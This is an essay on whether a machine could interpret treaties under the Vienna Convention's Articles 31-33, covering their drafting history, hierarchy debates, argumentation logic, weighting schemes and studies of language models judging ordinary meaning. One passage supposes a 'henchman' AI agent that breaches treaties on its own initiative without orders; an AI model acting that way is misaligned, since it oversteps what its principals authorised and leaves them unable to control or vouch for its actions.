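# Can a machine apply the Vienna Convention's rules of treaty interpretation?

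## The Vienna rules and the idea of an AI treaty enforcer

The Vienna rules are international law's rules for interpreting treaties. They are Articles 31, 32 and 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1969, and courts, arbitrators and foreign ministries use them routinely. Under these rules, an interpreter considers the treaty's words, the surrounding text, the treaty's purpose, what the parties did afterwards and, in some circumstances, the drafting record. Recent proposals would have AI systems obey treaties, or even enforce them. Any such system would need a procedure for interpreting the text, and the Vienna rules are the obvious candidate. Whether a machine could apply them depends on what each rule requires, which lawyers have disputed since the 1960s.

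### Treaties and disputes about their words

Article 2 of the Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever it is called and whether it consists of one document or several related ones. Article 26 requires the parties to perform a treaty in good faith once it is in force, and Article 27 bars a state from using its domestic law to justify not performing it.

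These duties are often indefinite because the words that state them are. Negotiators cannot foresee every situation, and sometimes they run short of time or can agree only on something superficial. Another cause, according to Ratner's *International Law Rules on Treaty Interpretation*, a guide to the rules as they apply to the two Brexit treaties, is that negotiators may settle a phrase in a conversation over drinks, leaving no record of what the parties meant to agree on or to avoid agreeing on.

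An 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany drew a boundary in southern Africa along the "main channel" of the river Chobe. The river splits in two around an island that Namibia calls Kasikili and Botswana calls Sedudu, so ownership of the island depended on which channel the phrase referred to. The two states took the question to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, which in 1999 chose the northern channel and so gave the island to Botswana.

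Ratner points out that governments constantly interpret treaties, both in confidential exchanges and in public, but only a handful of their disputes reach a tribunal. The tribunal may lack jurisdiction, which in international law generally depends on the consent of the states concerned, and governments often have reasons to avoid formal proceedings. Domestic courts also interpret treaties, but one country's courts do not settle the matter for another, a rule the EU and the United Kingdom included in their post-Brexit trade agreement. The parties acting together have the most authority. According to Villiger (2009), in *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a meaning that all the parties agree on becomes binding and counts as the correct one among them.

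### Where the rules came from

The Convention began in the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify international law. The Commission gave the law of treaties priority in 1949 and appointed the British lawyer James Brierly to draft the rules. His first report contained eleven articles, according to *History of the Convention*. Interpretation came up only in 1964, under a later rapporteur, Sir Humphrey Waldock. Scholars were then divided into several schools, some looking for the drafters' real intentions, some keeping to the text, and others giving most weight to the treaty's purpose. A few denied that legal rules of interpretation existed. The Commission wrote a compromise that each of the main schools could accept, and its *Reports of the Commission to the General Assembly* (1966) contained the finished draft articles with commentaries.

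States debated the draft in Vienna in the spring of 1968 and again in 1969. The main challenge came from the United States, whose delegate Myres McDougal said that the draft kept too closely to the text and "would prove totally unworkable". He wanted a list of eight relevant factors instead. The conference rejected the American amendment by 66 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions, and later adopted what are now Articles 31 and 32 by 97 and 101 votes respectively, with none against. Delegations still disagreed about whether the rules were new. By Villiger's count, seven thought that the draft recorded existing law, while five thought it new.

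That difference matters for states outside the Convention, which entered into force on 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties, according to the United Nations. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, so it does not bind the country as a treaty. Customary international law still does. It consists of rules that grow out of the general practice of states, where states follow the practice because they regard it as legally required. The International Court of Justice has repeatedly treated Articles 31 and 32 as a statement of custom. It did so in 2001 in *LaGrand*, a case that Germany brought against the United States, and in the same judgment it gave the same status to Article 33's rule for reconciling texts in different languages. Botswana and Namibia both accepted Article 31 when they argued over their island, although neither belonged to the Convention. The US State Department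 has said more than once that it regards the Convention as codifying custom.

Ratner calls the customary status of the rules universally accepted. Villiger was less certain in 2009, because he found that courts and governments often claimed to apply Article 31 but in practice applied only its first paragraph, or little beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. The emerging custom might therefore differ from the article's text. The Court has not changed its position in response, and a treaty drafter can safely assume that the rules bind the United States. But an instruction telling a machine to "apply the customary rules" could refer to the text of the articles or to what courts do with them, so two states might program their systems differently while each claimed to follow the same law.

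### What the three articles require

The table paraphrases the articles from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). An authentic text is a language version the parties have agreed is authoritative.

| Provision | Instruction to the interpreter |
|---|---|
| 31(1) | Read the treaty in good faith. Give its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. |
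| 31(2) | Treat as context the whole text with its preamble and annexes, plus (a) any agreement about the treaty that all the parties made in connection with its conclusion, and (b) any instrument that one or more parties made in that connection and the others accepted as related to the treaty. |
| 31(3) | Take into account, together with the context, (a) any subsequent agreement between the parties on the treaty's interpretation or application, (b) any subsequent practice in applying it that establishes their agreement on its meaning, and (c) any relevant rules of international law that apply between them. |
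| 31(4) | Give a term a special meaning if the evidence establishes that the parties intended one. |
| 32 | If useful, consult supplementary means, such as the preparatory work and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. Use them to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine it where Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. |
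| 33(1) | Where a treaty has several authentic texts, give them equal authority, unless the treaty or the parties provide that one prevails if they diverge. |
| 33(2) | Treat a version in any other language as authentic only if the treaty or the parties say so. |
| 33(3) | Presume that the terms have the same meaning in every authentic text. |
| 33(4) | If the texts still differ after Articles 31 and 32, and none of them prevails, adopt the meaning that best reconciles them, having regard to the object and purpose. |

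Article 31 uses the mandatory "shall" throughout, while Article 32 uses the optional "may". How the elements rank against one another is harder to settle, and the delegations in Vienna already disagreed about it. The articles are defaults, so parties can write other interpretive rules into their treaty. The articles also do not specify who the interpreter must be.

### A machine that reads treaties

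The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, has published a detailed proposal for a machine in that role, *Treaty-Following AI*. It concerns AI agents, which take an instruction in ordinary language and pursue it on their own, using tools such as web search. States could use such agents in intelligence, logistics or cyber operations. *Treaty-Following AI* calls an agent loyal only to its government a "henchman". Such an agent might break a treaty whenever a breach helped its government, without waiting for an order. It would have no conscience or fear of prosecution, and it would be less likely than a human official to leak. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach, and might well assume that it had. A government that intended to keep its word would then struggle to prove it.

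The paper's remedy is treaty-following AI, an agent that obeys its state except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. The idea adapts "Law-Following AI", an earlier proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for domestic law. If the constraint is built into the agent, the parties need fewer intrusive inspections of what officials order their agents to do. But each party needs to check that the other runs treaty-following agents and keeps running them, which the paper acknowledges is a new verification problem.

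Before it accepts a goal or takes an action, the agent would write out its legal reasoning in a loop of roughly this kind:

1. It looks for possible treaty problems in the goal itself and in the steps that it plans towards the goal.
2. It finds the provision that the conduct might breach and works through the plausible readings, using whatever method of interpretation governs the treaty.
3. If the text leaves doubt, and the treaty's design permits, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty, and ranks the readings.
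4. It estimates how likely the conduct is to be a breach and compares the estimate with a threshold of acceptable legal risk.
5. It refuses if the risk is too high. Otherwise it proceeds, or goes on to weigh ordinary costs and benefits.

An invented case shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose a treaty forbids the parties' agents to "attack" each other's power grids, and a ministry tells its agent to enter a neighbour's grid network and copy the plans, damaging nothing. On a narrow reading an attack requires damage, and the task is lawful. On a broad reading any hostile intrusion is an attack, and the task is a breach. If the agent gives the narrow reading a weight of 0.7 and the broad one 0.3, and has no doubts about the facts, then the probability of breach is 0.3. More generally,

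P(breach) = the sum of the weights of all readings under which the conduct would be unlawful.

The paper offers no such formula, but steps 3 and 4 imply some calculation of this sort. The addition is trivial, but the weights are harder to set because they have to come from interpretation. Where a treaty has no interpretive rules of its own, the paper directs the agent to use the Vienna rules.

A full legal analysis before every action would also take a lot of computing power. The paper suggests that agents might use a rough legal intuition to decide when a closer look is worthwhile, consult stored reasoning from similar cases, or ask specialised legal agents. Reusing stored reasoning would save computing power, but it would repeat any early mistake in every similar case that followed.

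According to the paper, nothing in the Convention bars a machine from validly interpreting a treaty. One might object that "good faith" refers to a state of mind that software does not have. The paper argues that this would complicate a machine's application of the rules but would not disqualify it as an interpreter. That answer is adequate for the limited role the paper considers.

### Governing oneself and judging others

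*Treaty-Following AI* describes an agent that interprets a treaty to govern its own conduct. The paper calls the agent's readings an "internal compliance mechanism" that would not bind third parties. The treaty's obligations stay with the states, and the agent treats the text as a limit built into its operation. An AI enforcer, by contrast, would need the parties to authorise it to decide whether they had complied with the treaty and to act on that decision, for example by suspending a party's access to a shared computing facility. The enforcer might run much the same loop as the agent, but it would need far more authority.

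Part of the reason is consent. A government can make its own agent as cautious as it likes without asking anyone, just as it can follow its own lawyers' advice, but it cannot impose its reading of a treaty on another government. A reading binds both only if they accept it or have agreed to let someone else decide, as states did when they created the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. An AI enforcer would need a similar grant of authority, with clear limits. The World Trade Organization's founding agreement formally reserved interpretation to a body of member states' representatives. Its dispute panels and Appellate Body still came to play a large role in interpretation, and members eventually contested the Appellate Body's position.

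An agent's mistakes also affect different states from an enforcer's. If an agent is too cautious, its own state loses an option, whereas an enforcer that misreads the treaty penalises a state that may have complied and may retaliate. A 30 per cent chance of breach may therefore be a good reason for an agent to hold back, but it is a very poor reason to impose a sanction.

*Treaty-Following AI* predicts that governments will want agents that favour their own side when several readings are defensible, much as foreign ministry lawyers do. The two sides' agents might then behave somewhat differently under the same clause, though the paper suggests that parties could tolerate small differences. An enforcer, however, has to apply one reading to everyone. It also has to find out what somebody else did, whereas an agent is assessing an action it is about to take. A cyberattack on a power station,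 for example, does not show whose agent carried it out, or whether an AI agent was involved at all.

The paper proposes tying the agents' readings to the rulings of a human tribunal, so that people keep the final say, and it stops short of an AI enforcer. States could go further, since the Vienna rules are defaults and the parties may agree on a different process for interpretation.

### When a step is operational

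States that submitted to an AI enforcer would want to know in advance roughly what they were agreeing to, and to be able to check afterwards that the machine had done it. A plausible, well-argued answer would not be enough. Each step of the procedure would have to be operational, which means passing four tests.

- Its inputs are identified. The parties can say which documents and facts the step uses, and where the list ends.
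- Its test is decidable. Given those inputs, the step yields an answer without an open choice between values, such as how much security is worth how much trade.
- Its result is reproducible. Systems that different parties have built separately reach the same answer from the same inputs. Running one model twice proves little, because a model can repeat its own error indefinitely.
- Its weight is fixed. The procedure settles in advance what happens when this step points one way and another step points the other.

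Article 84(1) of the Convention passes all four tests. Under it, the Convention entered into force on the thirtieth day after the thirty-fifth state deposited its instrument of ratification or accession. The inputs are the deposited instruments, and applying the rule is a matter of counting. Any two clerks will arrive at the same date, and no argument about the Convention's purpose can change it. Other steps may pass some tests and fail others. For instance, a treaty could name the exact archive that a machine must search but not say how much weight to give a document found there.

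A failed test means that a step requires someone's judgment, not that a machine would answer badly. Human judges also disagree about treaties, and Ratner, who denies that interpretation is "a formulaic exercise", still finds that the usual tools narrow the plausible readings, sometimes to a single one. When states go to a court, they have agreed to let the judges exercise that judgment. With an AI enforcer, they would have to accept the judgment of the machine, and indirectly of whoever trained it, or else draft the treaty so that the step requires no judgment. States would therefore need to know how much judgment the Vienna rules demand, and at which steps, before they handed the procedure to a machine.

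## Whether the rules form a hierarchy

The International Law Commission denied that Article 31 is a ranked list. A programmer reading it for the first time would probably take it for one, because its paragraphs are numbered and ordinary meaning comes in the first. A program based on that reading could try the ordinary meaning, stop if that produced an answer, and otherwise go on to the context, then to later agreements and practice, and finally to the drafting record under Article 32. This design would settle in advance which element prevails in a conflict, as an operational procedure has to.

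### One rule with several elements

The Commission's 1966 commentary describes interpretation under the draft article as "a single combined operation". The interpreter throws all the elements present in a case "into the crucible", and their interaction gives the legal meaning. The Commission was responding to some governments that seemed to fear the order of the paragraphs would look like a ranking. It used the singular in the heading, "General rule of interpretation", because the process is a single operation. The wording also links the paragraphs, because paragraph 2 defines the "context" that paragraph 1 mentions, and paragraph 3 adds further elements to consider "together with the context".

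The elements had to appear in some order, and the Commission said it had followed logic. The text came first because the members agreed unanimously that interpretation starts there. The context came next because it is part of the text or closely related to it. Later agreements, later practice and other rules of international law followed because they lie outside the text, but the Commission stressed that they are also obligatory and in no way inferior to the elements listed before them.

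Between 1964 and 1966, the International Law Commission moved the reference to rules of international law from paragraph 1 to paragraph 3. According to its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 text with commentary, it did so simply because such rules lie outside both the text and the context. The move would have been a demotion if the list were ranked.

The International Law Commission took the same position half a century later in *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), a set of conclusions on how the parties' later conduct affects a treaty's meaning. One conclusion repeats the phrase about a single combined operation and adds that the operation "places appropriate emphasis" on the various means. In the commentary, the Commission denies that Article 31(1) has any "primacy in substance". The Commission also chose not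 to name any particular means in that conclusion, even as an example, so that readers would not think it had priority regardless of the treaty or the case.

The only express ranking of the means of interpretation places Article 31 above Article 32. Supplementary means may determine a meaning only where Article 31 has failed to. Article 33(4) also comes late in the sequence, but it deals only with language versions that still disagree. The Commission reasoned that preparatory work predates the treaty's final wording and that negotiating records are often incomplete or misleading. Some scholars dispute even this ranking. Julian Davis Mortenson argues that states never agreed in 1969 to let a fairly clear reading exclude the drafting record. According to a reply to him on the international law blog Opinio Juris (2014), most judges and scholars accept that exclusion.

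### The case for putting the text first

Many lawyers still think Article 31 ranks the means of interpretation, and they have respectable evidence. By Villiger's count, only seven of the 38 delegations that commented on the draft articles in Vienna agreed with the Commission that all the means rank equally, while nineteen thought the article entrenched the classical textual approach. The International Court of Justice held in 1994, in a territorial dispute between Libya and Chad, that interpretation "must be based above all upon the text of the treaty", and it repeated this in 2004.

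Commentators who reject a formal hierarchy often still emphasize the text. In *Art.31 1969 Vienna Convention*, Sorel and Boré Eveno (2011) warn against reading Article 31's four paragraphs in hierarchical order, but describe the first paragraph as giving priority to the text. In *Goodnight Vienna?*, a lecture on the problems of the Vienna rules, the arbitration lawyer Romesh Weeramantry says it is uncontroversial that Article 31(1) does not rank its elements, but that the accepted approach focuses on the text.

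Others go further. In the International Law Commission's debate on its conclusions about later conduct, one member, Mr Rajput, called later agreements and practice an appendage to the context and said that interpreters should not give them undue emphasis. In a 1989 US Supreme Court case, Justice Antonin Scalia criticised the majority for relying on the practice of treaty signatories. He wrote that once the treaty's language resolves the issue, "there is no necessity of looking further".

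The Commission's own commentary gives this side some support. It describes the use of preparatory work to avoid an absurd result as an exception to "the rule that the ordinary meaning of the terms must prevail", and says the exception must stay narrow.

The reply is that an interpreter can start with the text without giving it more weight than the other elements, just as a doctor may take a patient's temperature first and still base the diagnosis on a blood test. The sentence saying that the ordinary meaning "must prevail" comes from the commentary on what is now Article 32, where the Commission was comparing the outcome of the general rule with the drafting record. Under the general rule, the interpreter finds the ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Purpose has therefore already had some influence on that meaning, so the sentence does not show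 that bare words override purpose.

This reply seems right about the article. It also weakens the argument from the nineteen delegations, because their speeches are part of the Convention's own drafting record. Anyone who thinks interpreters should not consult such records when a text is clear cannot easily use the speeches to override the heading "General rule".

The reply is less convincing as a description of what courts do. According to Villiger, the European Court of Human Rights has consistently used all the means in Articles 31 and 32, and in 1975 it called those in Article 31 a "unity". The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has traditionally cited only Article 31(1). The International Court of Justice has sometimes followed one practice and sometimes the other.

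Some elements may count more than others in a particular case, even though the rules form no hierarchy. When Villiger describes the means as having "equal value", he is referring to their legal status. The International Law Commission accepted in 2018 that the right emphasis may differ from one treaty, or one provision, to another. It added that the interpreter must find the proper emphasis in good faith and may not choose it at will. A judge can work with that instruction, but it doesn't give a programmer a number for how much the purpose should count, or a method for calculating one.

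### Interpretation as a contest between arguments

Computer scientists who work on law have faced this problem before. Early legal software, from the 1970s to the 1990s, drew deductions from rules that people had written. These rules had to be consistent, so they could not include two incompatible readings of the same word. Janeček and Sartor (2026) explain in *Legal interpretation and AI* that people therefore still had to do the interpreting.

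They illustrate this with a rule that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made famous, "No vehicles in the park". Suppose someone arrives on a bicycle. The software can ask the user whether a bicycle is a vehicle, which leaves the interpretation to the user. Or an engineer can add a rule beforehand that bicycles are vehicles. The engineer has then decided the case in advance, and a park officer who might have let in a small child on a small bike will find it hard to make an exception.

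Later researchers built systems that can hold conflicting reasons and work out which of them survive. The field is called formal argumentation, and it treats each canon of interpretation (a standard kind of reason for reading a text one way) as a defeasible rule, whose conclusion holds unless a stronger reason defeats it. Ordinary deduction does not behave like this. If all vehicles are banned and all bicycles are vehicles, then bicycles are banned, and no further fact can undo the conclusion. In defeasible logic a new reason can. Janeček and Sartor write the canon of ordinary language roughly as follows:

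IF reading term E as including C fits ordinary language, THEN E should be read as including C.

In their example, Tom wants to ride his bicycle in the park. The officer uses the ordinary-language canon to argue that "vehicle" includes bicycles, because people call anything that carries a person a vehicle. Tom's side uses a canon of purpose to argue that "vehicle" should exclude children's bicycles, because letting children cycle helps families enjoy the park and hardly disturbs anyone. The two conclusions contradict each other, so the arguments are said to "attack" each other in the field's vocabulary.

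The program then labels each argument IN or OUT. An argument is IN if no IN argument attacks it. An argument cannot attack a stronger one, so the outcome depends on a priority relation, which specifies which arguments are stronger than others.

If purpose is stronger than ordinary language, the officer's argument cannot attack Tom's, so Tom's is IN. Tom's argument does attack the officer's, so the officer's argument is OUT, along with every conclusion that rests on it. The officer has therefore failed to show that the bicycle is a vehicle. If ordinary language is stronger, the officer's argument is IN and Tom's is OUT, so the bicycle counts as a vehicle and Tom may not ride it.

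If the program has no information about which argument is stronger, each argument attacks the other, and there are two consistent ways to label them. Tom's argument can be IN and the officer's OUT, or the reverse. The program can report both answers or give no answer, but the logic gives no reason for choosing one over the other.

The Vienna rules fit this format well, up to a point. Each element of Article 31 can supply an argument for a reading, and arguments for incompatible readings attack each other. The rules also supply part of the priority relation. Article 32 restricts when the drafting record can defeat a reading reached under Article 31, and Article 31(4) lets an established special meaning displace the ordinary one. But when the ordinary meaning of a word supports one reading and the treaty's purpose supports another, Article 31 does not rank the two arguments.

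The legal scholar Ulf Linderfalk has tried to state the rules as explicit directives, and he runs into the same gap. In *Is Treaty Interpretation an Art or a Science?*, Linderfalk (2015) argues that the law settles some conflicts between directives but not others. For instance, a directive to avoid readings that make part of a treaty redundant normally takes precedence over one that favours the freedom of states, but the law does not settle which prevails when avoiding redundancy conflicts with serving the treaty's purpose. Linderfalk does not conclude that judges decide such cases irrationally, since they usually give reasons grounded in the Convention's framework. This is a fair defence of judges, but it does not help much with a machine, because two programs could both give good reasons and still disagree.

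The gap is partly deliberate. The Commission wrote in 1966 that interpretation is "to some extent an art, not an exact science". It thought it unwise to codify conditions for applying principles whose suitability depends on how the interpreter sees the circumstances.

Formal argumentation allows arguments about priority. Janeček and Sartor mention a possible argument that purpose usually prevails over ordinary language. A lawyer who favours the text would answer with the Court's 1994 judgment, and the program would then have to determine which of these two arguments is stronger.

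### What a choice of weights decides

A program could avoid all-or-nothing priorities by giving each element a numerical weight and adding up the results. In the earlier example, an agent copies a neighbour's grid plans, and an invented treaty bans "attacks". Reading A is narrow and requires damage, so the copying is not a breach. Reading B is broad enough to make it one.

Suppose a program scores each element between −1 and +1, where a positive score favours reading A and a negative one favours reading B. All these numbers are invented. The text gets +0.4, because people mostly use "attack" for something destructive. The context gets +0.1. The purpose gets −0.6, because the preamble speaks of protecting the grids from all interference. Later practice gets 0, since there has been none. Then

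total = 0.4 × (weight of text) + 0.1 × (weight of context) − 0.6 × (weight of purpose) + 0 × (weight of practice).

| How the program combines the elements | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All weights equal 1 | 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.1 | Reading B, a breach |
| Text counts double | 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.6 + 0 = +0.3 | Reading A, no breach |
| Text strictly first | The text favours A, so the program stops | Reading A, no breach |

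If the other weights stay at 1, the answer changes once the text's weight passes 1.25. Two states could therefore build AI enforcers that assign identical scores but reach opposite verdicts on the same conduct, because one sets the text's weight at 1.2 and the other at 1.3. Each state could claim to have placed appropriate emphasis on the various means, and nothing in Article 31 would prove either wrong.

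Adding the scores is itself questionable, because it treats the elements as separate. The Commission spoke of their interaction, and paragraph 1 requires the interpreter to find the ordinary meaning in the light of the purpose. Suppose that doing so lowers the text's score from 0.4 to 0.1. If the program then leaves the purpose out of the sum because it has already used it, the total at equal weights is +0.2 and the program chooses reading A. If it also counts the purpose separately, the total is −0.4 and it chooses reading B. It is unclear from the article whether the second calculation counts the purpose twice or gives it the proper weight.

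Weeramantry proposes an "interpretation schedule" for arbitrations, a checklist with a row for each element and columns for the two sides' submissions and the tribunal's decision. He finds that tribunals often skip elements, and the schedule would make that harder. But it has no row for combining the entries, so that difficulty would remain.

### Learning the weights from past judgments

If the rules do not state how much weight each element carries, past decisions might reveal it. A statistician could score how strongly each element favoured each side's reading in those decisions, record which reading won, and look for the weights that best reproduce the outcomes. A language model trained on judgments might learn something similar without anyone calculating it. Both approaches depend on several assumptions.

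Counting citations to each rule assumes that the decisions show what the tribunals weighed. Of the 258 awards and decisions that Weeramantry surveyed in disputes between foreign investors and states, 53 per cent referred to Article 31(1), 19 per cent to Article 31(2), 5 per cent to Article 31(3), 2 per cent to Article 31(4) and 26 per cent to Article 32. Article 32, which is optional, therefore came up about five times as often as Article 31(3), the mandatory paragraph on later agreements, later practice and other rules of law, which appeared in about 13 decisions.

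A model fitted to those data might well assign Article 31(3) almost no weight. The data would not allow it to distinguish whether the tribunals had considered that paragraph and given it little weight, had found no relevant practice to discuss, or had forgotten about it. The survey dates from 2008, and Weeramantry reports that references to the rules were becoming more frequent, so newer decisions would provide more data, though still only on what tribunals chose to write down.

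The method also assumes that the reasons in a judgment produced the result. *Cash value of the rules of treaty interpretation* describes a widespread view among international lawyers that the rules are often used to justify outcomes reached by other means. To the extent this is true, the learned weights would describe how judges defend their decisions, and a program that used them might decide new cases quite differently from the judges.

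The weights would also depend on whose judgments the machine learned from. According to the 2018 commentary, dispute bodies at the World Trade Organization seem to put more emphasis on the terms of the trade agreements, whereas the European and Inter-American human rights courts stress that theirs are human rights treaties. Pooling their judgments would produce an average that none of these bodies applies. Learning separate weights for each kind of treaty would match practice better, but it would leave fewer cases for each, and a treaty about AI would have no past cases of its own kind. Someone would have to decide whether it resembled a trade agreement or a human rights convention. The Commission declined to sort treaties by their nature, partly to avoid calling into question the unity of the interpretive process.

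Two states could still try a set of learned weights on a range of test cases and, if they liked the results, write the weights into their treaty. An AI enforcer could then apply the same weights every time. The weights would bind the states because they had agreed to them, regardless of whether a statistician had derived them from old awards or the negotiators had picked them.

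## Ordinary meaning

The Convention does not define ordinary meaning. Lawyers generally take it to be the meaning a treaty's terms have in normal use, given their context and the treaty's purpose. "Bank" therefore has one ordinary meaning in a treaty about rivers and another in a treaty about money laundering.

Language models learn from vast amounts of text, so several legal scholars and one federal judge in the United States have suggested that they could be used to find out how people normally use a word. Researchers have since tested this in a number of experiments. Whether it would help an AI enforcer depends partly on how well models identify normal usage, and partly on whose usage counts under treaty law.

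### Dictionaries, national publics and special meanings

A dictionary lists the senses a word can have, but an interpreter needs to know which sense it has in a particular clause. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body relied on this distinction in 2005, in a dispute that Antigua and Barbuda brought over American restrictions on online betting. The United States had opened its market to foreign suppliers of "other recreational services (except sporting)". It argued that "sporting" included gambling, and some English dictionaries supported it. The Appellate Body thought it too mechanical to equate ordinary meaning with dictionary definitions. It found the phrase still ambiguous after applying Article 31, so it turned to documents from the negotiations and decided the point against the United States.

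The ordinary meaning of a treaty term can also differ from what the public in one country would take it to mean. American judges often read a statute as an ordinary speaker of American English would. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts suggesting in court that the most useful method might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Two states have no shared public to poll in this way. In 1985 the US Supreme Court had to decide what counted as an "accident" to an airline passenger under the Warsaw Convention, a 1929 treaty on international air travel. Continental European lawyers had drafted the treaty in French, so the Court looked to French law for guidance on the word.

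Under Article 31(4), a term has a special meaning if the parties intended one. A state that alleges a special meaning has to prove it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, applied this rule in 1933, when Denmark and Norway both claimed part of eastern Greenland. Norway argued that "Greenland" in certain older documents meant only the colonised area on the west coast. The judges took the ordinary meaning to be the whole island, which was how maps used the name. They held that a party alleging an unusual meaning had to establish it, and that Norway had not done so.

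The International Law Commission cited that case in its commentary on what became Article 31(4). Some of its members thought the paragraph unnecessary. They pointed out that a technical sense is usually clear from the context, and is then the ordinary meaning in that context. Others wanted to keep the paragraph because it stressed the burden of proof.

Whether a machine classifies a meaning as ordinary or special can affect the outcome. Suppose the invented treaty on power grids uses the word "attack", which has a technical sense among network engineers. If the machine treats that sense as ordinary in a treaty about computer networks, it can adopt it at once. If it treats the sense as special, one state must first prove that both states intended it, and the Convention sets no numerical standard of proof. Drafters can avoid the problem by defining the term in the treaty.

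### Whose usage counts, and at what date

The Convention does not specify whose usage an interpreter should follow. Security engineers commonly call any hostile intrusion an attack, even one that only copies data. Military lawyers are used to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Suppose a good survey found that 80 per cent of engineers would call the copying of grid plans an attack, compared with 55 per cent of the general public and 20 per cent of military lawyers. Article 31 does not determine which figure to use. Nor does it set a threshold, so 55 per cent might or might not be enough.

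The date of the usage matters too, and the normal starting point is when the states made the treaty. In 1952 the International Court of Justice interpreted the word "dispute" in American treaties with Morocco from 1787 and 1836. It asked what the word had meant at those dates and concluded that it covered criminal cases as well as civil ones.

Some terms change their meaning as the treaty ages. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate part of Nicaragua's San Juan River for purposes of commerce. Nicaragua argued that "commerce" meant trade in goods, which would have excluded tourist boats. In 2009 the Court applied the word's present-day meaning, which includes carrying tourists. It reasoned that when states use a generic term in a treaty of indefinite duration, one should presume they intended its meaning to evolve.

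An interpreter therefore has to decide whether a term is generic before choosing which period's usage to consult. In a treaty on AI, a chip called "advanced" at signature may be commonplace within a few years, and the choice of period would then decide whether the treaty still restricts it.

### The main channel of the Chobe

In the dispute over Kasikili/Sedudu Island, Botswana and Namibia both understood the words "main channel" but disagreed about what makes one channel of a river the main one. The Chobe River passes the island to the north and to the south. Namibia put most weight on flow, and said that the southern channel carried most of the river's water. Botswana relied on several features, including depth and navigability, to argue for the northern channel.

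The International Court of Justice consulted reference works. A French dictionary of hydrology defined the main channel as the widest and deepest one, particularly the one with the greatest flow. An engineering glossary defined it as the middle, deepest or most navigable one. The definitions overlap but differ, and neither ranks its criteria. The 1890 treaty also contained no test for identifying the main channel. The Court decided it could not rely on a single criterion, because rivers differ from one another and along their own course. It examined depth, width, flow, the shape of the river bed and navigability, and was willing to use modern science to clarify words the parties had chosen in 1890.

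The northern channel was deeper and wider than the southern one. Its average depth was 5.70 metres by Botswana's figures, some two metres more than the southern channel's. The Court could not reconcile the two states' figures for flow, because the states defined the channels differently. Namibia regarded the visible southern channel as part of a much broader one that carries water when the river floods. The Court considered the river at low water, because a flood turns the area into something like a lake and nobody can tell the channels apart. It placed the boundary in the northern channel by eleven votes to four.

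Judge Rosalyn Higgins voted with the majority but doubted that it had found an ordinary meaning. She thought "main channel" had no ordinary meaning in international law or hydrology that could settle the matter. In her view, the Court was applying a rather general term from 1890 to a river that people now understand much better.

A machine could measure the two channels more precisely than any surveyor could in 1890. But someone would first have to decide whether to measure at low water, which criteria count, and which channel is the main one if one is deeper and the other carries more water. The Court did not rank the criteria, because it could reach a result without doing so. A language model asked for the ordinary meaning of "main channel" would probably produce a list of criteria much like those in the reference works.

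### Proposals to ask a language model

Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, two American law professors, proposed the method in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). They argued from a series of contract cases that language models could already interpret disputed terms well enough to replace more expensive methods in many disputes.

Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, tried the idea that year in two concurring opinions, in which a judge agrees with the result but adds separate reasons. In *Snell*, a contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline, and his insurance covered injuries arising from "landscaping". Newsom asked chatbots what the word ordinarily means and whether installing such a trampoline counted. In *Deleon*, the court had to decide whether a victim threatened with a gun had been "physically restrained", and Newsom asked chatbots about that phrase.

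*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) examines Newsom's reasoning. Newsom thought the best argument for using models was their training data, which ranges from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. He reasoned that models trained on this data should be able to predict how ordinary people use words. In *Deleon*, he more modestly described models as an aid to be used alongside dictionaries.

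A single chatbot reply does not show how far speakers agree, so Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), ran each of their questions 100 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model. They asked whether "vehicle" includes things such as a bus, a bicycle or a skateboard, and compared the replies with legal scholar Kevin Tobia's survey of more than 2,800 English speakers. Some wordings of the question failed, and the best one asked about beliefs and offered a graded scale of answers. They also asked the model about usage in the 1950s, which nobody can now survey directly.

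### Rewording the question

If a model measures ordinary meaning, its answer should not depend on trivial features of the question. Jonathan Choi tested this in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He took the five contract scenarios from *Generative Interpretation*, had a language model write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and measured how much the relative probability of the two possible answers varied across the paraphrases. The variation was considerable for different models and ways of processing their output.

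Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply that a court cares about how often the verdict changes, not how much the probabilities move. From Choi's published numbers for GPT-4.1, they calculate that the verdict flips in at most 3 per cent of paraphrases in two scenarios, 2 to 9 per cent in a third, and roughly 30 to 50 per cent in the other two. They add that Choi chose from the most contested questions that reach appeal courts. That is a fair defence of models in general, but many of the questions put to an AI enforcer would also be contested.

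They also point out that people vary. When people and models answered questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away, and two other models were 22.9 and 24.1 points away. On this measure, consulting a model is about as good as consulting one randomly chosen person. A survey does much better because individual errors partly cancel out. The average of 100 independent answers would typically be off by about two points, a tenth as much as a single answer.

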